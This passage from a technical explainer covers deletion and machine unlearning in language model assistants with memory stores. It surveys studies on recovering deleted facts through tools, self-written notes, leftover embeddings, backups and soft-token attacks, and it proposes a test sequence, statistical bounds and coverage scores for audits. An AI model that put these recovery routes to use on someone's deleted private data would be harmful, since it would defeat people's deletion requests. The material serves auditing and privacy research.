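| Add Abel, then Brandt | Abel, Brandt | Abel, Brandt |

All three histories end with the same two names. The list with gaps looks different each time, and the first row shows that the software deleted something between Brandt and Abel. Closing the gap would hide the deletion but would still reveal which of the other two names was added first. The alphabetical list is the same in every row, so it passes, provided the software also wipes the slot left over at the end.

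An HNSW graph fails this test even without deletion marks, because its links depend on the order in which entries were added. An operator could make it pass by rebuilding it from scratch after every addition or deletion, always inserting the current records in alphabetical order. A database that keeps a log of recent changes also fails.

This definition covers someone who looks at the store once. A stricter version covers someone who looks several times, and lets them learn only what the contents at those times reveal. Even the stricter version can't stop someone with yesterday's backup from comparing it with today's list and seeing that Karsten's name is missing. History independence also doesn't limit what someone can infer from the remaining contents, so records 3 and 4 could still reveal Karsten's birthplace even if the list is in alphabetical order.

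### Deletion compliance

Garg and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole company. Their leave-no-trace standard compares two worlds. In the real world, a person gives the company data and later has it deleted. In the ideal world, that person never contacts the company, and everyone else follows the same rules as in the real world. The company is deletion-compliant if nobody can tell the two worlds apart afterwards.

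Write $s$ for everything in the company's memory and $v$ for everything the rest of the world has seen, with $R$ for the real world and $I$ for the ideal one. Let $D$ be any test that looks at both and outputs 1 or 0. Then the definition requires

$$\left|\Pr[D(s_R,v_R)=1]-\Pr[D(s_I,v_I)=1]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ has to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the company uses stronger cryptography. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, the compliance is perfect.

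For the list of violin makers, let $D$ output 1 if the list has a gap. With the first kind of list, $D$ outputs 1 with probability 1 in the real world and probability 0 in the ideal world, which is the largest possible difference. With the alphabetical list, no test of the list alone can distinguish the two worlds.

The definition also covers what outsiders have seen, so a compliant company has to check who is asking for a record. It also can't keep customers' data on another company's servers, although many companies do. Garg and colleagues therefore offer a conditional version, in which a company complies if it forwards each deletion request and its storage provider meets a similar standard. A copy that survives at the provider counts as the provider's failure.

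Xu and colleagues are stricter about such arrangements. In their framework, an outside provider's confirmation of a deletion doesn't show that the provider has removed the data.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that the definition mixes up deletion with privacy, because it requires that no outsider can tell whether the deleted data was ever there. They propose a weaker definition without this requirement, which more kinds of company can meet. A history-independent store is enough to meet it.

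### When a tool supplies the answer

An assistant may also find a deleted fact by searching the web or querying a database, as many can do while answering. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested how this affects unlearning. They used NPO, the weight-editing method from the Cornell comparisons, on models from the Qwen family. One test, MUSE Books, asks about the Harry Potter novels, and another, RWKU, asks about famous people. The scores measure how much of the right answer appears in the model's reply, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

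| Model and test | Original | Unlearned | Original with tools | Unlearned with tools | After extra training, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, MUSE Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, RWKU | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, RWKU | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |

Unlearning made almost no difference once the 8B model had tools. This is expected, because the tools included web search, a database of passages from the Harry Potter books and another of documents about the famous people. The researchers had edited the weights and left the text in a store, which is the reverse of deleting a record from the Cornell store.

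The last column shows the effect of their remedy, which was to train the unlearned models further in simulated settings with tools. Another model scored each attempt, giving 1 point for a safe refusal, subtracting 2 for revealing the answer, and subtracting smaller amounts for trying to look it up. After this training, the 4B model used its tools on 63.6% of the RWKU questions about what it was meant to forget, down from 76.6%.

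This is behavioural suppression, because every passage is still in the database. It makes sense in the case Chen and colleagues have in mind, where a company releases a model and can't control which tools other people attach to it. They don't claim that every answer drawn from a cited source is a failure of unlearning.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested saved notes and a search tool in one experiment. They used each of three weight-editing methods to make two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, unlearn ten of TOFU's 200 fictional authors. They asked each of the six resulting models the same questions with its weights alone, with saved notes added to the prompt, with a tool that searched a fixed set of local pages, and with both the notes and the tool. The scores are token F1, averaged here over the six models.

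| Questions about | Weights alone | With notes | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten authors to forget | 29.7 | 33.7 | 12.9 | 20.6 |
| The other 190 authors | 34.9 | 56.8 | 17.3 | 39.8 |

With notes, five of the six models scored higher on the authors they were meant to forget, where a higher score means less forgetting. The largest increase was for a Qwen model that had seemed to forget the most, with a score of 16.8 on its weights alone. It scored 30.1 with notes and 36.9 with both notes and search, the highest score of any complete system. So the ranking of the methods on weights alone didn't predict which system would forget best.

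It is hard to tell where the extra correct words came from, because *Can Agents Truly Forget?* states in one place that the notes and pages hold no record of the forgotten authors and in another that they cover all 200 authors. With notes, the average rose by only 4 points for the ten forgotten authors and by 22 for the rest. Equal coverage should have helped both groups about equally, so the gap suggests that the notes held little or nothing about the ten. Their small increase might then come from notes about other authors, which either prompted the model to recall what its weights still held or supplied common phrases.

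With search, scores for the other authors fell about as much as scores for the ten authors, so the drop doesn't show that searching helps a model forget. With search alone, the Qwen models gave an empty answer to between 25% and 58% of the questions about the ten authors. Low token F1 scores are also hard to interpret. In one example from Lin and colleagues, an answer about the wrong author scored 16.9, higher than the average for search. Their main results also don't include a retain-only model for comparison.

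### How a model can refill its own store

An assistant that writes its own notes can put a deleted fact back without any outside source. Suppose the weights hold Karsten's birthplace:

1. The operator deletes every record that reveals the birthplace.
2. A user asks where Karsten was born. The search finds nothing, so the model answers "Aldermouth" from its weights.
3. The software saves the conversation as a new note.
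4. The next search for her birthplace returns the note.

The store now contains the fact again, although the operator's deletion was complete at the time. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. Backflow can also run in the other direction, if a note left in the store is used to train a later model. The Cornell model only reads its store, so it can't put a deleted fact back.

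Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, a proposed remedy, changes the store first and then the model's weights. The software adds the targeted notes' identifiers to a blocklist so searches skip them immediately. It uses a record of which notes came from which to find and remove items that depend only on the targeted notes, then deletes the targeted notes and their embeddings. It does not rebuild the index until the blocklist has more than 100 entries.

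An item stays if it has another source, so a summary written from two messages could survive the deletion of one and still contain the deleted message's facts. The blocklist works by identifier, so it wouldn't catch a new note that states the same fact. This is why the weights have to change too.

For the weights, the method makes the model uncertain about the targeted questions. It minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+\lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0\right)$$

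where $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the ordinary loss on the questions to keep, $p_\theta$ is the model's probabilities for answers to the questions to forget, and $p_0$ is the probabilities from a model with random, untrained weights. KL measures how far apart the two sets are, $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts, and $T$ flattens both sets of probabilities. Cleaning the store first means that this training doesn't take place with the deleted notes still in front of the model.

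Wang and colleagues tested the method on a medical model with 8 billion weights and had it forget 100 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection. The last column shows how well an attacker can tell whether a question was in the training data, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

| What they changed | Right on questions to forget | Right on unseen questions | Attacker's score |
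|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| The store only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| The weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

In a separate check of the store, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% on questions about the information to be forgotten, and went from 54% to 56% on questions about the information to be kept. The store therefore lost most of the targeted information, with no sign of damage to the rest.

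The accuracy of 73% is harder to interpret, because it is too low by the standard of a retain-only model. Such a model, never trained on these 100 questions, would probably get about 91% of them right, as it does with unseen questions, and the original model was already close to that. The model that scores 73% has learned to do badly on questions it could otherwise answer from general medical knowledge. The attacker's score does move in the right direction.

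The argument for changing the weights and the store together also rests mainly on the attacker's score. Cleaning the store as well as the weights lowered accuracy on the questions to forget by only 1.3 points, less than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues illustrate backflow with a case study, so we don't yet know how often assistants refill their stores this way. Private facts that the model can't work out from general knowledge would make a more informative test than exam questions.

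The blocklist also fails the strict definition of deletion compliance, because it shows that the system once held something and deleted it. Garg and colleagues mention a possible looser definition that would let a company remember that it deleted something, but not what it deleted.

### Failing to forget and learning again

A person who forgets an address and later looks it up still forgot it. Likewise, a system that finds a deleted fact again still forgot it if the fact was in a place the deletion request didn't cover and nothing left over from the deleted record led the system there.

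| Where the answer comes from | What has happened |
|---|---|
| An embedding still in the index file | Failure to forget |
| A backup that the operator restores | Failure to forget |
| A note that the model wrote from its weights | Failure to forget, if the request covers the fact |
| A database of the same text, attached as a tool | Depends on who runs it |
| A public web page found by an ordinary search | Learning the fact anew |
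| The same page, opened through a saved link | Failure to forget, if the link came from the deleted record |
| A user who mentions the fact again | Learning the fact anew |

The fact in the refilled note came from the weights, which held it throughout, and nobody supplied it again. The note is easily mistaken for new information because it is newer than the deletion. A request to forget the fact was therefore never fully carried out. If the request was only to undo one disclosure, and the weights had learned the fact from public text, a system that never received the disclosure could have written the same note.

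Whether the Harry Potter database counts as new learning or a failure to forget depends on who runs it and what they agreed to remove. A company that edits a model's weights and releases the model can't control whether a developer later attaches the books as a tool, so for that company the database counts as new learning. If one operator runs both the model and the database and has agreed to remove the text, leaving it in the database is a failure to forget.

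The operator can't delete a public web page that contains the fact, and a control assistant that was never exposed to the fact would also find the page with the same search tool. But the control wouldn't have a link that the assistant saved in an earlier session, and without that link the assistant might never have found the page. Lin and colleagues include such links among the ways an assistant can recover deleted information.

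None of this helps someone who never wants the fact revealed. Xu and colleagues therefore include a reintroduction policy in the deletion request, which states whether the system may take in the information again and with whose permission. Karsten could let the assistant save her birthplace if she mentions it herself, but not if it finds the town on a website.

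## Tests that tell removal from recovery by another route

Each experiment so far has checked only some of the routes back to a deleted fact. Raeesi and Roed tested the weights and the store's own search, Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of surviving records, and Chakraborttii and colleagues looked for leftovers on disk. A tester can combine these methods to find out whether a fact is gone and, if it isn't, where it survives.

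### One test sequence

1. Ask for the fact before deleting anything. A right answer rules out the possibility that the system never knew the fact or that the question doesn't bring it out.
2. Delete the fact under a rule written down in advance, and list what the rule removed. This prevents a later argument about whether a surviving record was supposed to go.
3. Ask again with the store and any outside tools switched on, then with the tools off, then with lookups blocked as well. The point at which a right answer disappears shows which source it depended on.
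4. Give the model all the surviving relevant records, then ask the same question without them. If it fails both times, the search didn't simply miss records that would have given the answer.
5. Put the same questions to a never-exposed control. This separates what the system kept from what it could have guessed or learned elsewhere.
6. Inspect the store, index files, caches, logs and backups for copies that no question reaches.
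7. Repeat the tests after the system has written new notes, rebuilt its index and restored a backup, in case the fact was only temporarily out of reach.

The tester should start each test from a fresh copy of the system, because asking a question can change it. An assistant that answers correctly may save the answer as a note, which would then appear among the surviving records. Relearning tests also change the system, because they update the weights. Xu and colleagues add that the tester has to fine-tune the control in the same way.

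A test needs to check whether the system can recall the fact before the deletion, a step that is easy to skip. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a pilot that removed one exchange from each of 16 long chat histories. The system had recalled the target in only ten of them beforehand, so a failure on the other six would have shown nothing about the deletion. Saleh and colleagues had no such baseline, so they could show that codes survived deletion, but not what share of the recoverable codes the deletion had removed.

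A comparison with the control can include token probabilities as well as answers. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* compares the probabilities the model gives every token in its vocabulary at the start of the answer with those from a state that never stored the exchange. This could reveal a model that still replies "unknown" but has become slightly more likely to say "Aldermouth".

A deletion report cannot replace inspecting the files. *HEAMS* (2026) describes MilaMem, a prototype memory system for assistants that hides deleted memories but keeps them in a raw log. MilaMem's deletion report confirms only that the system hid the chosen memories, not that it hid every other mention of the same information.

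The inspector also has to search for the embedding, which is a list of numbers that a text search for "Aldermouth" won't find. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared the deleted embeddings in ChromaDB's index file with the originals and found a cosine similarity above 0.999, so the file still held the same embeddings. An operator who has already destroyed the originals could embed the deleted text again and search the file for the result.

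Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after index rebuilds, after new queries have filled the cache, and after replicas reconnect. A replica is a second copy of the store, often on another server. If it was offline during the deletion, it may copy the deleted record back when it reconnects. MilaMem periodically checks its stored memories for duplicates and contradictions, so a test that ends before the next check can't show how that check affects the remaining records.

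### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results to expect if the fact is really gone, or if it survives in one of four places.

| Test | Removed | Held in the weights | Rebuilt from other records | Left on disk | Fetched from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store and tools on | Wrong | Usually right | Often right | Wrong | Right |
| Tools off | Wrong | Usually right | Often right | Wrong | Wrong |
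| Tools off, lookups blocked | Wrong | Usually right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model given surviving records | Wrong | Right, even without them | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Never-exposed control | Wrong | Wrong | Right if those records arrived separately | Wrong | Right |
| File inspection | No copy | No copy | Supporting records only | Copy | No copy |
| After new notes, a rebuild and a restore | Wrong | Usually right | Often right | Right if the copy comes back into use | Right |

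The results in the first five rows are the same whether a fact is gone or remains only on disk. Questioning alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a tester who can't inspect the files can't rule out a leftover copy.

The entries for the weights include "usually" because the model may write "unknown" after a failed lookup even when the fact is in its weights, and because it has had little training in answering with lookups blocked. The entries for other records include "often" because the search may miss some of those records.

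More than one explanation can be true at once, so it makes sense to finish the sequence of tests even after the fact has turned up in one of them. If the model answers correctly with lookups blocked, it will probably also answer correctly when given the surviving records, whether or not those records reveal the fact. To find out whether they do, the tester would have to give them to a different model that doesn't know the fact.

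### Three facts with different results

Suppose a violin dealer runs an assistant on a limited memory language model, with the small store and a web search attached. The dealer deletes three facts: Karsten's birthplace, her workshop's alarm code, and that another maker, Brandt, trained in Cremona. The control is a matched assistant that never received these facts but has all the other records.

| Test | Karsten's birthplace | Alarm code | Brandt's training |
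|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | Right | Right | Right |
| Store and web search on | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Web search off | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Web search off, lookups blocked | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Model given surviving records | Right | Wrong | Right, even without them |
| Never-exposed control | Right | Wrong | Right |
| File inspection | No copy | Copy in last night's backup | No copy |
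| After restoring the backup | Right | Right | Right |

The assistant infers Karsten's birthplace from records 3 and 4, which name her hospital and its location. It no longer gives the answer when it can't look anything up, so the answer came from the store. The control gives the same answer because the dealer had entered those two records separately. The deletion worked if the dealer only wanted to undo the original disclosure, but it failed if Karsten wanted nobody to find out where she was born.

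In the alarm code example, the assistant's answers to every question suggest that the code was completely deleted. Only inspecting the files reveals the copy in the backup, and restoring that backup makes the assistant give the code again. The dealer can fix this by deleting the backup or removing the code from it.

When asked about Brandt with lookups blocked, the assistant still answers "Cremona", but so does the control. Cremona is an obvious guess because the town is famous for its violin makers. The weights may still hold the fact, but this result isn't evidence that they do. The dealer could ask about a deleted detail that is harder to guess, such as the year Brandt finished training. If the assistant got that right with lookups blocked and the control got it wrong, the weights would be the likely source.

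### Reading a store directly

The operator can read every record in a store of triplets without querying the model. Reading is harder, but sometimes still possible, when the store mixes all its entries into one set of numbers.

Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, describes a small language model called Kathleen that predicts text one byte at a time, where a byte is roughly a letter. Kathleen has a separate memory for exact details of the text it is reading. This memory is a single list of 2,048 numbers. To store a byte, the software combines a code for the byte with an address computed from the seven bytes before it, and adds the result to the list. In its simplest form, the memory is

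$$m=\sum_t \beta_t\,(k_{t-1}\circledast v_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the code for the byte at position $t$, $k_{t-1}$ is its address, and $\beta_t$ is how strongly the model chose to write it. The operation $\circledast$ combines two lists of numbers into one and can be approximately reversed. To look something up, the software computes the address of the current text, reverses the operation, and checks which byte's code the result most resembles.

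Because the memory is a sum, the software can erase a fact by recalculating that fact's terms and subtracting them. Fountzoulas tested this on texts that each contained five made-up facts, erasing one of the five. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted a fact's bytes. Random guessing would get 3.8% right, or about one letter in 26.

| Text length | All facts, before | Erased fact | Other four facts | Erased fact, memory alone |
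|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82.5% | 4.3% | 84.1% | 3.5% |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0% | 3.1% | 84.5% | 2.6% |

The last column is the most informative. Kathleen normally adds the memory's scores for each possible byte to scores from the rest of the network. A fact could therefore remain in the memory but be outweighed by the other scores, much as a filter can hide an answer the model still stores. When Fountzoulas used the memory's scores alone, accuracy on the erased fact was still at chance. The four other facts remained readable, so the subtraction hadn't just broken the memory.

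This is stronger evidence than a wrong answer from the whole model, but accuracy counts only the model's best guess, so a very faint preference for the right letter could survive. The addresses may also leave a trace, because the bytes just after a fact have addresses that depend on its last few letters, and subtracting only the fact's own terms would leave those entries in place. In principle, someone who knew the following text might use them to recover the end of the fact.

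The software also needs the text of the fact to calculate what to subtract, so an operator who has already destroyed that text cannot erase the fact this way.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose a test finds no leaks in $n$ independent trials. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

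The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and even that rate would mean 54,600 leaking facts in the full Cornell store.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a test of 600 deleted facts finds no leaks, and 60 of those facts are home addresses, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.5% for the whole set but 5% for the addresses.

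The trials also have to be independent. With lookup off, Raeesi and Roed found no leaks in 600 trials on the released database, which would put an upper bound of 0.5% on the leak rate if the trials were independent. But they cover only 100 facts, with six prompts each. If the weights don't hold a fact, changing the prompt won't make the model produce it, so it is safer to count 100 trials, which gives a bound of about 3%.

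Even that bound holds only if every fact was a fair test. Before the deletion, the prompts that start a short profile worked best, scoring about 82%. If we count only the 82 or so facts that those prompts could bring out, the bound rises to about 3.7%.

The deletion test in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* has a similar problem, because each of its 50 conversations held three planted codes. Where the test found no surviving codes, the upper bound on the survival rate is 2% if the 150 codes survive independently, but 6% if codes in the same conversation tend to survive or disappear together.

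A test can also miss leaks that do happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the search for them was. If a test detects a share $s$ of real leaks, the bound becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{ns}$$

With 100 facts and a test that detects only a quarter of leaks, the bound is 12%. If the test can't detect leaks at all, $s$ is zero and no number of trials gives a bound.

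Zhang and colleagues deleted the messages that stated each secret from Session RAG, which retrieves whole sessions of a conversation. With Qwen3.8-Flash, one of the models they tested, the assistant then failed on all 114 questions about secrets that connect several people or organisations. The rule of three would put recovery through the assistant's own search below about 2.6%. But when the researchers gave the same model the surviving clues, it answered 113 of the 114 questions correctly. The bound was valid for what the assistant says in ordinary use, but it gave almost no information about what could still be worked out from the store.

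Changing how the information is stored can also raise the recovery rate from zero to a high level. Saleh and colleagues' main experiment included 50 cases in which separate records held the parts of a code, and none of the eight questioning strategies recovered a complete code. In their later experiment, with labelled parts and a rule for joining them, the models rebuilt most of the codes. The first experiment alone could therefore have given the false impression that splitting a secret across records protects it.

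A low average recovery rate over many facts isn't much comfort to someone like Karsten, who cares about one fact. Even if a tester asks for her birthplace 100 times, with some randomness in the model's answers, and never gets the right one, the chance of success on each attempt could still be 3%. At that rate, an attacker who asked another 100 times would have about a 95% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

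### False alarms and lost answers

A right answer after the deletion can also mislead, because some tests supply the answer. One attack on unlearned models uses soft tokens, which are lists of numbers inserted where the embeddings of ordinary words would go. The attacker adjusts these numbers until the model writes the wanted text. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about three soft tokens were enough to produce the answers about TOFU's fictional authors. The attack worked on models that had learned the answers, models that had then unlearned them, and unmodified models that hadn't trained on them. The paper found no significant difference in how many soft tokens each needed.

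The attacker has to know the wanted answer to adjust the soft tokens' numbers, so the tokens can carry that answer into the model. A tester can check by using the attack to extract something false, such as that Karsten was born in Tarrow. If the false answer is as easy to extract as the true one, the attack is supplying the answers. Extracting the true answer from a control model that was never exposed to the fact would show the same thing.

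A test that gives the model all the surviving records also needs a control. Zhang and colleagues removed each secret's disclosure and all its listed clues, then gave the model the rest of the conversation, and it recovered none of the secrets. This shows that the model wasn't guessing and that the list of clues had no obvious gaps. Without this check, a tester who overlooked a clue would not give it to the model and might wrongly conclude that the fact was gone.

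Scoring can also make the opposite error and miss a right answer. This happened to Saleh and colleagues when the answer format didn't match their software. They hadn't kept the replies from some earlier runs, so they can't tell whether the zero scores from those runs were correct.

A format mismatch could reverse a result. When the formats matched, saving a recovered code as a note made Qwen more likely to give it again in a later session. When they didn't match, saving the code seemed to reduce successes from 72 to 55 out of 76, although all 76 replies contained the code both with and without saving.

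To catch such faults, the tester can keep every raw reply and include questions about some facts that the operator hasn't deleted. If the software marks those replies wrong when they contain the right answers, the scoring is at fault. Searching the full text of each reply for the right answer will find most of the answers the scoring missed, but it can also create false alarms. For example, a reply that lists ten possible towns would be marked correct if Karsten's birthplace were among them. Someone should therefore read at least a sample of the replies.

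### Counting the routes a test has covered

Xu and colleagues propose two scores for how much of a system a test has covered. The tester lists the known routes to the fact and gives each route $p$ a weight $w_p$ for its importance. Let $z_p$ be 1 if the tester completed the tests on that route and 0 if not. Let $b_p$ be 1 if the route passed those tests, meaning that what remained of the fact was below a limit set in advance, and 0 otherwise. Then

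$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{test}}=\frac{\sum_p w_p z_p}{\sum_p w_p},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pass}}=\frac{\sum_p w_p z_p b_p}{\sum_p w_p}$$

Suppose an operator has deleted Karsten's old address, 12 Quay Street, and tests five routes.

| Route | Weight | Tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the store | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Cached replies | 2 | Yes | No |
| Combinations of other records | 2 | Yes | Yes |
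| Weights | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Last night's backup | 1 | No | – |

The weights add up to 10. The tested routes account for 9 and those that passed account for 7, so the scores are 0.9 and 0.7. Reporting both scores instead of one distinguishes the known failure from the missing test.

The scores depend heavily on how the operator divides the system into routes. Suppose the operator splits the search of the store into three routes (by name, by street and by date), each with a weight of 3, and all three pass. The total weight is now 16, and the scores rise to 15/16 and 13/16, or about 0.94 and 0.81, even though the system hasn't changed. Xu and colleagues therefore say that comparing systems requires using the same list of routes and the same rule for the weights.

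Neither score is a probability that the fact is gone. A passed score of 0.7 doesn't make the address 70% forgotten, because the address is still in the cache. The scores also cover only the routes that someone listed. If the operator overlooked the note that places Karsten above the Bluebell Bakery, both scores could be 1 even though anyone who can find the bakery can work out the address.

Xu and colleagues pass a deletion only if every listed route passes, under every kind of access and at every time tested, so a system with a pass score of 0.99 still fails. They also require the system to keep doing its other tasks well and to leave unrelated information mostly unchanged, because otherwise an operator could pass by switching the assistant off.

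### The evidence each kind of forgetting needs

How much testing is enough depends on which of the four criteria the operator claims to have met.

| Criterion | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system no longer gives the answer | It answered before the deletion and, with everything switched on, no longer does under many wordings, and someone has checked the raw replies |
| No route leads to the fact | The same, plus failure with lookups blocked, failure when given all surviving records, and the same results after later changes |
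| No copy remains | Inspection of the store, index files, caches, logs and backups, plus evidence about the weights |
| The system is as if it had never held the record | A proof from how the system works, or a close match with a never-exposed control in both its answers and its stored state |

Tests can't prove that no route leads to the fact, because there is always another question to ask. An operator can honestly report only that the tested routes failed, with a bound on how often they might still work. If outsiders can download the weights, the tests also have to include probes and relearning.

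To show that no copy remains, an operator could inspect the store and its backups without querying the model. The weights are harder to check because nobody can read them like a list of records. The best evidence that they don't contain the fact is that the model never processed it in training. Otherwise, probes and relearning tests should find no more of the fact in the weights than in those of a control model that was never exposed to it. These tests give weaker evidence because a better test might still find something.

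A system can meet the last criterion and still answer correctly, because the control may also answer correctly. An equivalence test on enough facts would be better evidence that the system's answers match the control's than a TOFU p-value above 0.05. If the model is isolated and its store derives nothing from its records, the operator can rely on the argument from the design and only has to check that the software deleted the record.

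Karsten could test the first criterion herself by asking the assistant about her birthplace in as many ways as she can think of. Testing the other three requires access to the records, the weights or the disks, so the operator, or an auditor the operator lets in, would have to do it.
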